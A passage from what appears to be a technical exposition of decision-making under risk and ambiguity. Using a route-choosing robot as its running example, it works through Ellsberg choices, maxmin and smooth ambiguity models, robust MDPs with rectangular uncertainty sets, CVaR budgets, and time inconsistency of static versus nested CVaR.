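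For the robot, if disutility equals cost, the same r gives the short route a risk-weighted cost of 16.9, so the robot takes the detour. Buchak's rule is then a distortion risk measure, one of the weighted averages of CVaRs described earlier. CVaR alone fits her theory poorly, because the theory is usually stated with an r that always rises with p, and under CVaR r is zero for improvements that only the best outcomes reach. A mixture of CVaR and the mean avoids this problem.

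Defenders of expected utility can answer that a person who turns down a sure million and wins nothing also suffers regret. If regret counts as part of the outcome, expected utility can recommend A and D. However, if theorists may redescribe outcomes this freely, the axioms of expected utility rule out almost no choices.

Buchak's rule needs a probability for every outcome, so it cannot replace a missing prior. The Ellsberg choices concern that problem.

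### The Ellsberg choices on two strips of ground

Daniel Ellsberg described his choices in 1961 using urns of coloured balls, some in known proportions and some not. In the robot's case, the choice is between two strips of ground. Surveyors have established that the chance of losing the robot on one strip is exactly 1 per cent. The other strip is unsurveyed, and the chance there is known only to be between 0 and 2 per cent. All other costs are as before, so the expected cost is 13.5 on the surveyed strip and between 11.5 and 15.5 on the unsurveyed one.

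The owner sends her robot over the surveyed strip, where the chance of loss is known to be 1 per cent. This choice alone is consistent with expected utility, since she may believe that the chance on the unsurveyed strip is higher. Somebody then offers her a free ticket that pays 200 if a competitor's robot sinks on whichever strip she names. She again picks the surveyed one, because she wants to know her odds. An expected-utility maximiser would make that choice only if she believed that the chance on the unsurveyed strip was below 1 per cent, so no single probability fits both choices.

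Experiments have confirmed that people typically choose this way with Ellsberg's urns, according to Machina and Siniscalchi, although some experiments with losses instead of gains have found a preference for unknown odds. A choice can be common without being rational, so defenders of this one have looked for principles that would support it.

### Axioms for maxmin expected utility

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave such principles for maxmin expected utility, which is the Γ-maximin rule stated for utilities. They kept several conditions from ordinary expected utility but replaced independence with two weaker axioms.

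| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The agent can compare any two options, and its ranking has no cycles |
| Continuity | If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixtures of f and h are better than g and others are worse |
| Monotonicity | An option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall |
| Non-degeneracy | The agent is not indifferent between all options |
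| Certainty independence | Mixing two options with the same sure result, in the same proportion, never changes their order |
| Uncertainty aversion | If two options are equally good, a random choice between them is at least as good as either |

An uncertainty-averse agent can value a hedge, such as the earlier coin toss between the wheeled and tracked robots. Mixing an option with a sure result provides no hedge, so the agent has less reason to change its ranking. Dean and Ortoleva (2012), in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, extend this idea of hedging to gambles with known probabilities, so that one axiom covers both the Allais and the Ellsberg choices.

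Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it ranks options by their minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. Someone who finds the axioms reasonable therefore has a reason to use this rule. The theorem does not show which set the evidence supports, because it derives a unique set from the agent's preferences, just as Savage's theorem derives a single prior.

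Many people think it is too cautious to consider only the worst prior. Ellsberg suggested taking a weighted average of the expected utility under the agent's best estimate and the lowest expected utility under the other priors that seem reasonable, with more weight on the best estimate when the agent is more confident in it. With equal weights and a best estimate of 1 per cent, the unsurveyed strip has a value of 14.5, halfway between 13.5 in the worst case and 15.5 under the best estimate.

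### The smooth ambiguity model

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed another alternative in 2005. As Machina and Siniscalchi explain, the agent assigns a probability to each possible model, calculates its expected utility under each, applies a second function φ to these results, and averages the transformed values using the models' probabilities. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. When the agent minimises costs instead of maximising utility, a convex φ expresses ambiguity aversion because it penalises differences in expected cost between the models.

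Suppose φ(x) = exp(θx), where x is the expected cost under a model, and the owner thinks the chance of loss on the unsurveyed strip is equally likely to be 0 or 2 per cent. The sure cost that she regards as equally bad is

(1/θ) · ln[½ exp(11.5θ) + ½ exp(15.5θ)].

This is about 13.7 at θ = 0.1 and 14.8 at θ = 1, and it approaches the maxmin figure of 15.5 as θ grows. All of these are below the detour's cost of 16, so the robot would still cross if the detour were its only alternative. If the two possibilities were 0 and 4 per cent, the average expected cost would be 15.5, but the smooth model would give 16.3 at θ = 0.1, so the robot would take the detour.

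The model makes caution a matter of degree, and its calculations resemble ordinary expected-utility ones. However, it requires a probability for each model, the prior that the agent could not write down. Machina and Siniscalchi add that an agent's choices do not in general reveal φ and these probabilities separately. An observer may therefore be unable to tell whether a cautious owner dislikes ambiguity or believes that the ground is bad.

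### Three bridges and the problem of changing plans

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) argues that the Ellsberg choices look reasonable only when the agent makes a single decision. Its examples use an urn, but the same numbers fit a robot that must cross a river after a storm. Exactly one of three bridges, A, B and C, is down. The chance that it is A is one third, and the chance that it is B or C is two thirds, but nobody knows how the two thirds divides between B and C. A route that includes the broken bridge costs 10, and any other route costs nothing.

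| Bridges on the route | Chance of including the broken bridge | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 3.3 |
| B | 0 to 2/3 | 6.7 |
| A and C | 1/3 to 1 | 10 |
| B and C | 2/3 | 6.7 |

The Γ-maximin robot prefers the route over bridge A to the route over bridge B, but when both routes also cross bridge C, it prefers the one over B and C. This violates the sure-thing principle. If C is down, the routes over A alone and B alone both succeed, and the two routes that also cross C both fail, so adding C to both routes should not change which one the robot prefers. A defender of Γ-maximin can reply that C does matter, because the route over B and C has a known chance of failure and the route over B alone does not.

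Now suppose that scouts will report whether C is down before the robot chooses between A and B. If C is standing, the chance that A is down, which was one third, could be anything from one third to 1. The worst-case cost is then 10 for A and 6.7 for B, so a robot that had planned to use A switches to B. There are three ways to deal with this reversal.

If the robot does not foresee that it will change its plan, it can lose money for nothing. Suppose it can commit to B for free, or pay 0.1 to choose between A and B after the report. It plans to use A, so it pays. If C is standing, it then switches to B. If C is down, A and B are both sound, so B would have served as well as A. Either way, the robot would have saved 0.1 by committing to B.

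If the robot does foresee the reversal, it will avoid the report. Choosing A without the report has a worst-case expected cost of 3.3. If the robot waits for the report, it will end up choosing B, which raises that cost to 6.7. It would therefore accept up to 3.3 in extra cost to avoid receiving free information.

The robot could also force itself to keep to its original plan, but its choice would then depend on money already spent. Suppose every route crosses C unless the owner pays for a bypass, which she must do before the report. She plans to use A with the bypass and B without it, and buys the bypass if it costs less than 3.3. If C turns out to be standing, the bypass is useless, and the choice between A and B is the same whether or not she bought it. But a robot that keeps to the plan still uses A if she bought the bypass and B if she did not.

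Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument can then be put as follows.

1. An agent that makes the Ellsberg choices and changes its beliefs only in response to facts will sometimes reverse its plans.
2. Depending on how it handles these reversals, it can pay more in every case, refuse free information, or base its choice on sunk costs.
3. A rational agent does none of these things.
4. Therefore, the Ellsberg choices are not rational.

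They take their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, who call a choice rational if the agent would not regret it after seeing an analysis of the decision. They think an agent who saw the three consequences would be embarrassed.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff reject the assumption that beliefs should depend only on facts. Under their rule, the robot in the bypass example would discard every prior that gives B less than a one-sixth chance of being down. If C is standing, A and B then have equal worst-case costs, so the robot has no reason to abandon A. Without the bypass, it would keep all its priors. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that two agents with the same information would hold different beliefs only because they had made different plans.

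A defender can also question the third premise, that the agent must ignore how it reached a decision. This premise applies the sure-thing principle over time, so someone who rejects the principle need not accept it. That reply is somewhat convincing in the sunk-cost example, but much less so when the robot gives up 0.1 and gains nothing whatever happens. The argument is therefore strongest against a robot that applies Γ-maximin afresh at each step without looking ahead. Designers can prevent the pointless loss by having the robot commit to a complete policy at the start, if they accept that its later choices will depend on that policy.

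Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest why the Ellsberg choices feel right. In everyday life, whoever offers a bet with unknown odds may know more than the person taking it or may have rigged it, so suspicion is sensible. People then apply the same suspicion to urns that nobody can rig. On this account, the owner should be wary of an unsurveyed strip recommended by a contractor who is paid per crossing, but has no such reason to distrust the ground itself.

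### A more pessimistic prior

A Bayesian can agree that the owner should avoid the unsurveyed strip and suggest that she use a more pessimistic prior. If her average estimate of the chance of loss there is 1.5 per cent, the expected cost of crossing it is 14.5, and she chooses the surveyed strip while still maximising expected utility. She should then want the ticket for the unsurveyed strip, which the Bayesian considers sensible. A higher chance of loss is bad for the robot's owner but good for a ticket holder, so no single prior is pessimistic about both the crossing and the ticket.

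The reply is that the evidence does not single out 1.5 per cent or any other figure in the range. In *Rejoinder*, their answer to critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

Spreading belief evenly over the possibilities does not solve the problem, as John Maynard Keynes pointed out in 1921. If someone knows only that a one-pound weight has a volume between 1 and 3 cubic inches, treating all volumes as equally likely gives different odds from treating all densities as equally likely. The robot's route can depend on a similar choice. Suppose the chance of loss is between 0.5 and 4 per cent, which means one loss per 25 to 200 crossings on average. If every percentage is equally likely, the average chance is 2.25 per cent, and the two routes tie. If every number of crossings from 25 to 200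 is equally likely, the average chance is about 1.2 per cent. The expected cost of crossing is then 13.9, so the robot crosses.

Under Γ-maximin, the worst case is 4 per cent on either description, so the set of priors does not depend on an arbitrary choice of units. It still depends on the choice of endpoints, and a Bayesian can fairly ask why the evidence should support 4 per cent as the upper limit any more than it supports 1.5 per cent as the average.

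### Caution as a substitute for a calculation nobody can finish

One can also accept all of the axioms and still use a risk measure. On this view, the agent ought to maximise expected utility, but it cannot list every failure, estimate every probability and trace every later consequence. Applying a cautious rule to a simplified problem may bring it closer to the choice that maximises expected utility than calculating an exact average from the same incomplete figures.

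kilobug's argument that unresolved gambles complicate planning rests partly on these grounds. When a reader told him to put that burden in the utility function, he answered that the function should contain only what the agent values for its own sake. If it also included the effect of each choice on the agent's ability to maximise it, the function would refer to itself, and he saw no reason to think that anyone could compute it in finite time. Another commenter suggested that a risk probably has less utility than it seems to have when considered alone, so risk aversion may correct the estimate.

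The earlier example of a delivery robot that nobody can replace shows how such a correction can work. The table compares three rules over 200 deliveries, using the same figures. The first rule uses the full calculation, while the other two consider the cost of only one trip at a time.

| Rule | Expected total, robot irreplaceable | Expected total, robot replaceable for 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the expected total over all deliveries | 2,028 | 2,500 |
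| Minimise the expected cost of each trip | 1,083 | 2,500 |
| Minimise the CVaR of each trip at level 0.3 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If the robot is irreplaceable, CVaR does nearly as well as the full calculation, because the extra weight it puts on the loss makes up for leaving out the value of future deliveries. It goes wrong only on the last 23 deliveries, by keeping the robot on the detour. If the owner can replace the robot, there is no omitted value to make up for, and the same caution leaves her 500 worse off.

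This defence therefore has to be made case by case, with evidence that the simplified calculation leaves out more harm than benefit. It also changes how someone should choose the level α. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish AI agents that act as proxies, which should copy their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose risk attitudes developers should set or constrain to get good outcomes. If caution is a legitimate preference, as Buchak holds, an owner can ask for a robot as cautious as she is. If it is only a substitute for a longer calculation, the designers should set α by checking the robot's choices on problems they can solve in full.

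## Robust planning against a set of possible models

A long route passes through many states, and an agent may doubt its transition probabilities in every one of them. A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) extends the Γ-maximin rule to this situation. It replaces the single nominal model with an uncertainty set U of transition models and scores each policy by its expected cost under the worst model in the set. The agent looks for the policy π that attains

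min over π of max over P ∈ U of E[Z | π, P],

where Z is the total cost of a run. Grand-Clément traces the idea back to 1973 and describes it as an active area of research since the mid-2000s.

Within each model, the agent considers only the mean outcome, so it is still risk-neutral about chance. Rigter considers this natural when the agent will run the same policy many times, because good and bad luck then average out. An irreplaceable robot may not get enough runs for that to happen.

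### One step of robust value iteration

Suppose first that an imaginary opponent, often called nature, picks the transition probabilities separately for every state and action, from a set U(s, a). The lowest worst-case cost J then satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

J(s) = minₐ max over p ∈ U(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) · [c(s, a, s′) + J(s′)].

The only change from the ordinary equation is the maximum over p. Robust value iteration starts from a guess for J and applies the right-hand side repeatedly.

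One such step determines which route the robot takes. Suppose the robot's designers give a range for each probability on the short route instead of a single figure.

| Outcome | Total cost | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 10 | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Delay | 15 | 3% | 10% | 8% |
| Breakdown | 50 | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Loss | 210 | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |

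To find the worst case, the planner first gives every outcome its lowest probability. These probabilities add up to 89.5 per cent. It then assigns the remaining 10.5 percentage points, starting with the outcome that has the highest cost. It adds 1.5 points to loss, 4 to breakdown and the last 5 to delay. The expected cost of crossing is then 16.4, while the detour costs 16, so the robot takes the detour.

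If the trip ends at a destination, one backward pass through the states is enough. If it never ends, the planner multiplies J(s′) by the discount factor γ, and each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.95, 90 sweeps reduce the error at least a hundredfold. The planner can find the worst model for a fixed policy in the same way. Grand-Clément shows that this problem is an ordinary MDP in which the opponent is the agent and the transition probabilities are its actions.

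### Building the uncertainty set

*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) distinguishes three types of model set. Parametric sets describe the models through a few unknown quantities, moment-based sets limit averages and similar statistics, and discrepancy-based sets contain every model within some distance of a reference model. Applications typically use discrepancy-based sets, with a model estimated from data as the reference.

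The choice of distance affects what the opponent can do. If the designers limit the sum of the absolute changes in probability to ε, the opponent moves a probability of ε/2 from the best outcome to the worst. For the robot, the two routes tie at ε = 0.025, when the opponent moves 1.25 percentage points from no failure to loss. If the designers instead limit relative entropy, the distance that defines entropic value at risk, the routes tie at a radius of about 0.005. A limit on absolute changes lets the opponent give some probability to a listed failure that has never happened, but a limit on relative entropy keeps any probability of zero at zero.

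Data can determine the size of the set U. If the method for building U produces a set that contains the true model at least 95 per cent of the time, the robust policy's true expected cost is no higher than the calculated worst case at least 95 per cent of the time. This guarantee needs no prior over the models, but the 95 per cent confidence must apply to all states at once. After 299 safe crossings of one cell of ground, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of losing the robot there falls below 1 per cent. To claim this for three cells at once, with the permitted 5 per cent error split equally among them, the robot needs 408 safe crossings of each.

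### How separate worst cases exaggerate danger

A set is rectangular if the opponent's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in any other. The name comes from geometry, where the points with x in one interval and y in another form a rectangle.

Suppose the short route crosses three unfamiliar cells, each with a chance of loss somewhere between 0 and 1 per cent. Ordinary travel, delays and breakdowns still cost 11.5 on average over the whole route, and a loss adds 200. Working backward, the planner adds the following worst-case costs of loss:

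- from the third cell, 0.01 × 200 = 2;
- from the second, 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 2 = 3.98;
- from the first, 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 3.98 = 5.94.

The total chance of loss is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97 per cent, and crossing costs about 17.4. The robot takes the detour.

Now suppose a survey shows that at most one of the three cells is soft and the rest are safe. The worst-case chance of loss on the route is then 1 per cent, the expected cost is 13.5, and the robot crosses. The limits on each cell are unchanged. The survey only rules out models in which several cells are soft at once, which a rectangular set always includes.

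Test data can support the same conclusion. If a robot completes the whole route 299 times without a loss, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of loss is just under 1 per cent both for each cell and for the whole route. A planner that keeps only the three cell bounds loses the tighter bound on the route and can overestimate the risk. The overestimate grows with distance, since separate limits of 1 per cent allow a total chance of loss of up to 9.6 per cent over ten cells and 39.5 per cent over fifty.

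Assuming the worst case for each cell separately does not always exaggerate the overall risk. If the same rain softens all three cells, they are at their worst at the same time, and 2.97 per cent is the right worst case. The designers therefore need to know how the failures are related as well as how likely each one could be.

### Why planners still use rectangular sets

The robust Bellman equation cannot use the survey. For each cell it takes the worst probability for that cell alone, which is still 1 per cent, so it again returns 17.4. Grand-Clément proves that the equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, or becomes rectangular once it includes all mixtures of its models.

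Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case reward of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time. One proof, which Grand-Clément adapts from Joel Goh and coauthors, uses an agent that moves along roads between sites and earns a reward only at its home site. The opponent picks the transition probabilities, but the probabilities of moving into each site must also add up to 1, which links the choices at different sites. The opponent minimizes the reward by keeping the agent away from home as long as possible, and the longest possible absence is a round trip that visits every site once. Calculating the worst-case reward would therefore solve the well-known hard problem of determining whether the roads allow such a trip.

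Some linked sets are still manageable. In the survey example, the planner can add to the state whether the opponent has already used its one bad cell. If it has not, the worst-case cost of loss is 2 from every cell, since the opponent gains nothing by waiting and can strike only once. The backward calculation then gives the correct 13.5. Chow and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Mannor, Mebel and Xu that showed robust MDPs are tractable when the probabilities can deviate only a limited number of times during a run.

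The best robust policy also depends on whether the opponent chooses before or after the agent acts. Under sa-rectangularity, it chooses after, picking a model separately for every state and action. Under the weaker s-rectangularity, it chooses before and must pick one model for all the actions in a state, which can make randomising worthwhile. In the earlier example of the wheeled and tracked robots, an sa-rectangular opponent can make the ground soft for the wheels and firm for the tracks. A coin toss between the vehicles then costs 18, no better than either vehicle alone, so the owner takes the detour, which costs 16. An s-rectangular opponent has to choose one kind of ground for both vehicles, so the coin toss costs 15 and beats the detour. If only one quantity is uncertain in each state, a robust policy never needs to randomise between more than two actions.

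### What a robust policy can learn

If a rectangular set is also closed and convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its models, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The set then also contains a single model under which every such policy is optimal in the ordinary sense. In the three-cell case, this model has a 1 per cent chance of loss in each cell. The robust robot therefore chooses the same route as a risk-neutral robot that is certain of this pessimistic model.

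Such a policy is easy to store, but it does not adapt to experience. In an example from Grand-Clément, a robot must leave its yard through one of two gates each day. One gate is always open and the other always shut, but nobody knows which, and trying the shut gate carries a penalty of 1. If the robot has to follow the same rule every day, it can do no better than toss a coin each time, for an expected total penalty of 25 over 50 days. If it has a memory, it can toss a coin on the first day and use the open gate from then on, which reduces the expected total to 0.5.

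If the designers make the set convex, it also includes models in which a random gate is open each day. When each gate is equally likely to be the open one, remembering past days does not help, so the worst-case cost rises to 25 for every policy, including the one that learns. The extra models therefore remove the reason to explore. Designers who know that the ground does not change from day to day should keep that fact in the model.

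### Sets with shared causes

Researchers have looked for sets that link states but keep the planning problem easy to solve. In an r-rectangular set, each state's transition probabilities combine a few unknown distributions, called factors, in known proportions. One factor might describe what happens to the robot on mud, and the designers might know how much mud each cell contains but not how dangerous mud is.

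The papers that introduced these sets claimed that the sets were tractable. Grand-Clément, in notes dated November 2026, points out that this holds if the reward for a step does not depend on where the step leads. Otherwise, finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, even with a single factor. Grand-Clément credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding the proof. Planners can often meet the condition by changing the model, for example by applying the robot's penalty of 200 in a separate "lost" state instead of on the step that leads there.

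When the condition holds, however, the worst-case cost is the same as if the opponent chose separately for every state and action. The same version of mud is the worst in every cell, so the opponent loses nothing by having to use it everywhere. Shared causes therefore make the model more realistic but no less pessimistic. The survey, by contrast, lowered the worst-case cost because the opponent had to choose between the cells.

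*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines the two approaches by using shared factors in some states and separate choices in the rest. This allows for uncertainty sets that neither approach can describe alone. The combination suits a robot that crosses both mud and unrelated hazards, but the designers still have to know which states share factors.

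### A budget for the whole run

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also links the opponent's choices. By the theorem of Chow and colleagues described earlier, the CVaR of the total cost is the worst expected cost when the product of the opponent's factors along any run is limited to at most 1/α.

The proof uses the fact that the probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities. When the opponent multiplies each transition probability by a factor, it multiplies the probability of the whole run by the product of those factors. Capping that product at 1/α gives exactly the set of distributions in the dual representation of CVaR. The proof requires an opponent that can respond to everything that has happened so far, including the cost already incurred, although in the theorem as stated, each factor depends only on the step and the two states it connects.

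The budget matters most when several things must go wrong in the same run. Suppose the robot is lost only if its main pump and then its backup pump both fail, each with a nominal probability of 10 per cent. The nominal chance of loss is 1 per cent. With a rectangular set that allows a threefold error at each step, the worst-case chance is 30% × 30%, or 9 per cent. With a total budget of 3, which corresponds to CVaR at level 1/3, it is 3 per cent. Chow and colleagues cite a result by Osogami that connects rectangular sets with nested risk, where the agent applies a risk measure at every step. They consider both very conservative, because the worst case can occur at every step.

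For the three cells, the budget makes almost no difference. Suppose the nominal chance of loss is one third of 1 per cent in each cell. An opponent with a total budget of 3 can triple that chance in all three cells, because a robot can be lost only once and so no run uses the budget more than once. The total chance of loss is then about 3 per cent under either rule. A budget on each run therefore cannot replace the survey's finding that only one cell can be bad.

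Chow and colleagues tested the approach in 2015 on a simulated grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and with probability 0.05 the vehicle moved to a random neighbouring cell instead. Hitting an obstacle carried a penalty of 40 and ended the run. They computed a risk-neutral policy and a policy for CVaR at level 0.11 on the original map, then tried both on 20 altered maps, where each obstacle had a 50 per cent chance of moving by one cell. In 400 runs, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy 5 times. On successful runs, the average penalty was 18.1 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.9 for the CVaR policy.

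The cautious policy avoided nearly all the failures at a cost about 4 per cent higher, but the theorem does not fully explain this result. Moving an obstacle into a free cell raises the probability of a collision there from zero to one, and multiplying zero by a finite factor cannot produce that change. A more likely explanation is that a path with enough room for a random slip also has enough room for an error in the map.

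### Less severe criteria

A planner can also keep the set of models but judge policies by a less pessimistic criterion than their performance under the worst model. Suppose the designers consider three models of the short route, in which the ground is sound (probability 0.6), soft (0.3) or marshy (0.1). The chance of loss under these models is 0, 2 and 4 per cent respectively, which gives crossing an expected cost of 11.5, 15.5 or 19.5.

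| Criterion | Crossing | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the models | 13.5 | 16 | cross |
| Cost exceeded with probability at most 10% | 15.5 | 16 | cross |
| Cost exceeded with probability at most 5% | 19.5 | 16 | detour |
| Mean over the worst 20% of models | 17.5 | 16 | detour |
| Half the mean, half the mean over the worst 20% | 15.5 | 16 | cross |
| Worst model | 19.5 | 16 | detour |
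| Largest regret | 3.5 | 4.5 | cross |

A percentile criterion chooses the policy with the lowest limit on cost that holds under all but a small share of the models. Like value at risk, it ignores how bad the excluded models are. At the 10 per cent level, the robot would still cross if the marsh were certain to swallow it under those models. Averaging over the worst share of models avoids this fault. Soft-robust criteria are less cautious still, and average over all the models, sometimes with extra weight on the bad ones, as in the fifth row.

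These criteria require a prior probability for each model, which robust planning was meant to avoid. Minimax regret can be used without a prior. A policy's regret under a model is its expected cost minus that of the best policy for that model, and the agent picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Crossing has a regret of 3.5 if the ground is marshy and none otherwise. The detour has a regret of 4.5 if the ground is sound, so the robot crosses.

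Regret also has a drawback, because it depends on options that the agent does not take. Suppose the owner also has a boat, which costs 12 on a marsh and 30 on any other ground. The boat's largest regret is 18.5, so she would never choose it. But having the boat available raises the regret of crossing a marsh to 7.5, while the largest regret of the detour stays at 4.5. The robot therefore switches to the detour, even though the boat is never used.

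Regret is also hard to compute over many steps, because the planner has to compare each policy with the best one for every model. Rigter developed an approximate method that can also plan in blocks of several steps, which captures more of the dependence between uncertain quantities but requires more computation. Rigter has since withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the work, that the method was exact under certain assumptions.

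### Planning as a game with a belief over models

Percentile criteria and similar criteria use only the expected outcome within each model, so they don't account for the chance of a bad run. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, account for both this chance and uncertainty about which model is correct. Their agent starts with a prior over MDPs, updates it by Bayes' rule as it observes transitions, and maximises the CVaR of its total reward. Their example is an automated taxi that does not know how busy the roads are today and may also meet a series of red lights. Either can delay a journey through the city centre, and the worst delays occur when both happen.

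Rigter and colleagues extend the budget theorem to this case. The opponent can now change the prior as well as the transition probabilities, but the product of the factors by which it multiplies probabilities along a run cannot exceed 1/α. In the robot example, a budget of 4 lets the opponent double the probability that the ground is soft and then double the chance of loss on soft ground. The single number α therefore sets the owner's caution about both the model and bad luck, whereas a credal set lets her choose the two separately.

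The planner treats the problem as a game. The agent picks an action, the opponent picks factors for the possible next states within its remaining budget, and chance picks the next state. The remaining budget is then divided by the factor for that state. The agent's state includes everything observed so far, so the agent can learn during a run and plan for what it might learn. Including this history makes the game too large to solve exactly except in small cases. Rigter and colleagues search it by simulating many possible continuations, as Go programs do, and use a statistical model to choose which of the opponent's infinitely many options to try next.

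They tested the method on two problems. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet in each of six rounds without knowing its chance of winning. In a driving task, a car navigates four types of road with unknown travel times. The table shows the CVaR that each method achieved over 2,000 runs. These are rewards, so higher is better.

| Method | Betting, α = 0.03 | Betting, α = 0.2 | Driving, α = 0.03 | Driving, α = 0.2 |
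|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game search | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Dynamic programming with the full belief | 10.00 | 20.77 | too slow | too slow |
| Dynamic programming with the average model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Gradual improvement of a policy | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| Maximising the expected reward | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

Rigter and colleagues report that their method significantly outperforms the alternatives, but it came first in only one of the four comparisons and was close behind the leader in the other three. Dynamic programming with the full belief scored slightly higher in both betting tests but was too slow for the driving task, and each of the other alternatives did badly in at least one test. At level 0.2 in the betting game, the four cautious methods were within about one and a half standard errors of one another. Caution also lowered the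 mean reward in the driving task, from 50.2 for the agent that maximised it to 38.3 at α = 0.2 and 29.6 at α = 0.03.

The clearest result is that an agent planning with the average model underestimates the risk of repeated losses. Under the agent's prior, the mean chance of winning a round is 10/11, but most of the belief lies close to 1 and a small part close to 0. An agent that treats every round as having a 10/11 chance puts the probability of losing all six at less than one in a million. Under the full prior it is about 1.9 per cent, because an agent that loses one round is probably in a game with a low win probability. The average-model agent at α = 0.03 therefore planned for the worst outcomes of the wrong distribution, and its worst 3 per cent of runs ended with no money. A robot would make the same mistake if it averaged its beliefs about the ground and then treated each crossing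 as an independent risk.

Dynamic programming with the full belief took about 8,600 seconds for the betting game, while the game search took 18 or 79 seconds per run, depending on α. But the dynamic programming only has to be done once, so at α = 0.2 it takes less total time than the search after about 110 runs. The search also has to recalculate the agent's belief at every point it examines, which rules out complicated priors. In every test, Rigter and colleagues drew the true model from the agent's own prior, so the results do not apply to an agent whose prior is wrong.

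## Why risk measures are hard to apply over a sequence of decisions

Dynamic programming works for expected cost because the expected cost of a run equals the average, over the possible next states, of the expected costs from there on. A planner can therefore find the best action in each state without knowing how the agent got there. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the total cost can't be broken down this way, because whether a run belongs to the worst fraction α depends on all the other ways the run could have gone. As a result, an agent that minimises CVaR can make a plan and later prefer to abandon it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

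### A plan that the agent later wants to change

Suppose a robot's trip has two stages. The first costs 200 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. If the first stage costs nothing, the robot chooses between a sure cost of 6 and a gamble that costs 50 with probability 0.05. The robot's owner wants to minimise CVaR at level 0.45.

| Time of comparison | Certain cost | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
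| Before the first stage | (0.10 × 200 + 0.35 × 6) / 0.45 = 49.1 | (0.10 × 200 + 0.045 × 50) / 0.45 = 49.4 | certain cost |
| After a good first stage | 6 | 0.05 × 50 / 0.45 = 5.6 | gamble |

When a robot plans from the start, trips with a bad first stage fill 10 of the 45 percentage points in the tail. The other 35 come from trips with a good first stage, which make up 90 per cent of all trips. The robot therefore evaluates the second choice over the worst 35/90 of those trips, a level of 0.389, at which the gamble has a CVaR of 6.4. If it instead applies the level of 0.45 afresh after a good first stage, it averages the possible loss of 50 over a larger share of trips, and the gamble's CVaR falls below 6. The preference changes at a level of 2.5/6, or about 0.417.

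Decision theorists call this time inconsistency. If the owner cannot make the robot stick to its plan, it will take the gamble, and the trip's CVaR will be 49.4 instead of 49.1. She should be willing to give up as much as a third of a unit in advance to prevent that.

The levels that agree with the original plan average to α when weighted by the branch probabilities. In the example, the level is 1 after a bad first stage and 0.389 after a good one, so the average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.389 = 0.45. The robot should therefore become more cautious after a good first stage and less cautious after a bad one. Resetting the level to 0.45 at every stage removes both adjustments.

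Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example in which bad luck causes the reversal. Restated in costs, their agent finishes at no cost with probability 0.9. Otherwise it must choose between a certain cost of 2 and a gamble that costs 4 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9. At α = 0.1, the gamble is better when evaluated from the start, with a CVaR of 1.3 against 2 for the certain cost. But if the agent reaches the choice and applies α = 0.1 again, the gamble has a CVaR of 4, so the agent takes the certain cost.

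### Static and nested risk

A static risk measure applies once, to the total cost of the whole run. Nested risk applies a risk measure at every step to the cost of that step plus the risk of what follows. For CVaR, the nested recursion is

J(s) = minₐ CVaR(α) of [c(s, a, s′) + J(s′)],

which is the ordinary equation with CVaR in place of the average over s′. The agent applies the same rule in a state whenever it gets there, so it never wants to change its plan. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) derived such equations for a general class of one-step risk measures, both for runs of limited length and for discounted runs without end. It also gave a policy iteration method, with a proof that the method converges.

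Nested CVaR is easy to compute but measures something different from static CVaR. Suppose α = 0.1 and a route has several independent steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 100.

| Steps | Expected cost | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR | Chance that every step fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 110 | 200 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 285 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

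With two steps, both fail in 1 per cent of runs and exactly one fails in 18 per cent. The worst tenth of runs therefore consists of all the double failures and some of the single ones, so the static CVaR is (0.01 × 200 + 0.09 × 100) / 0.1 = 110. The nested calculation starts with the last step, whose CVaR is 100, and adds that to every outcome of the first step. The first step's own CVaR is also 100, so the total is 200.

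Static CVaR is the average cost of the worst tenth of trips. Nested CVaR is like a deposit that the owner must renew at every step. Today's deposit has to cover the average of the worst tenth of tomorrow's possible deposits, each of which already allows for the worst tenth of the day after. Caution compounds because each step adds a margin to a figure that already includes the later margins. Static CVaR at this level lets the opponent raise probabilities by up to a factor of 10 over the whole run, while nested CVaR allows up to a factor of 10 at every step.

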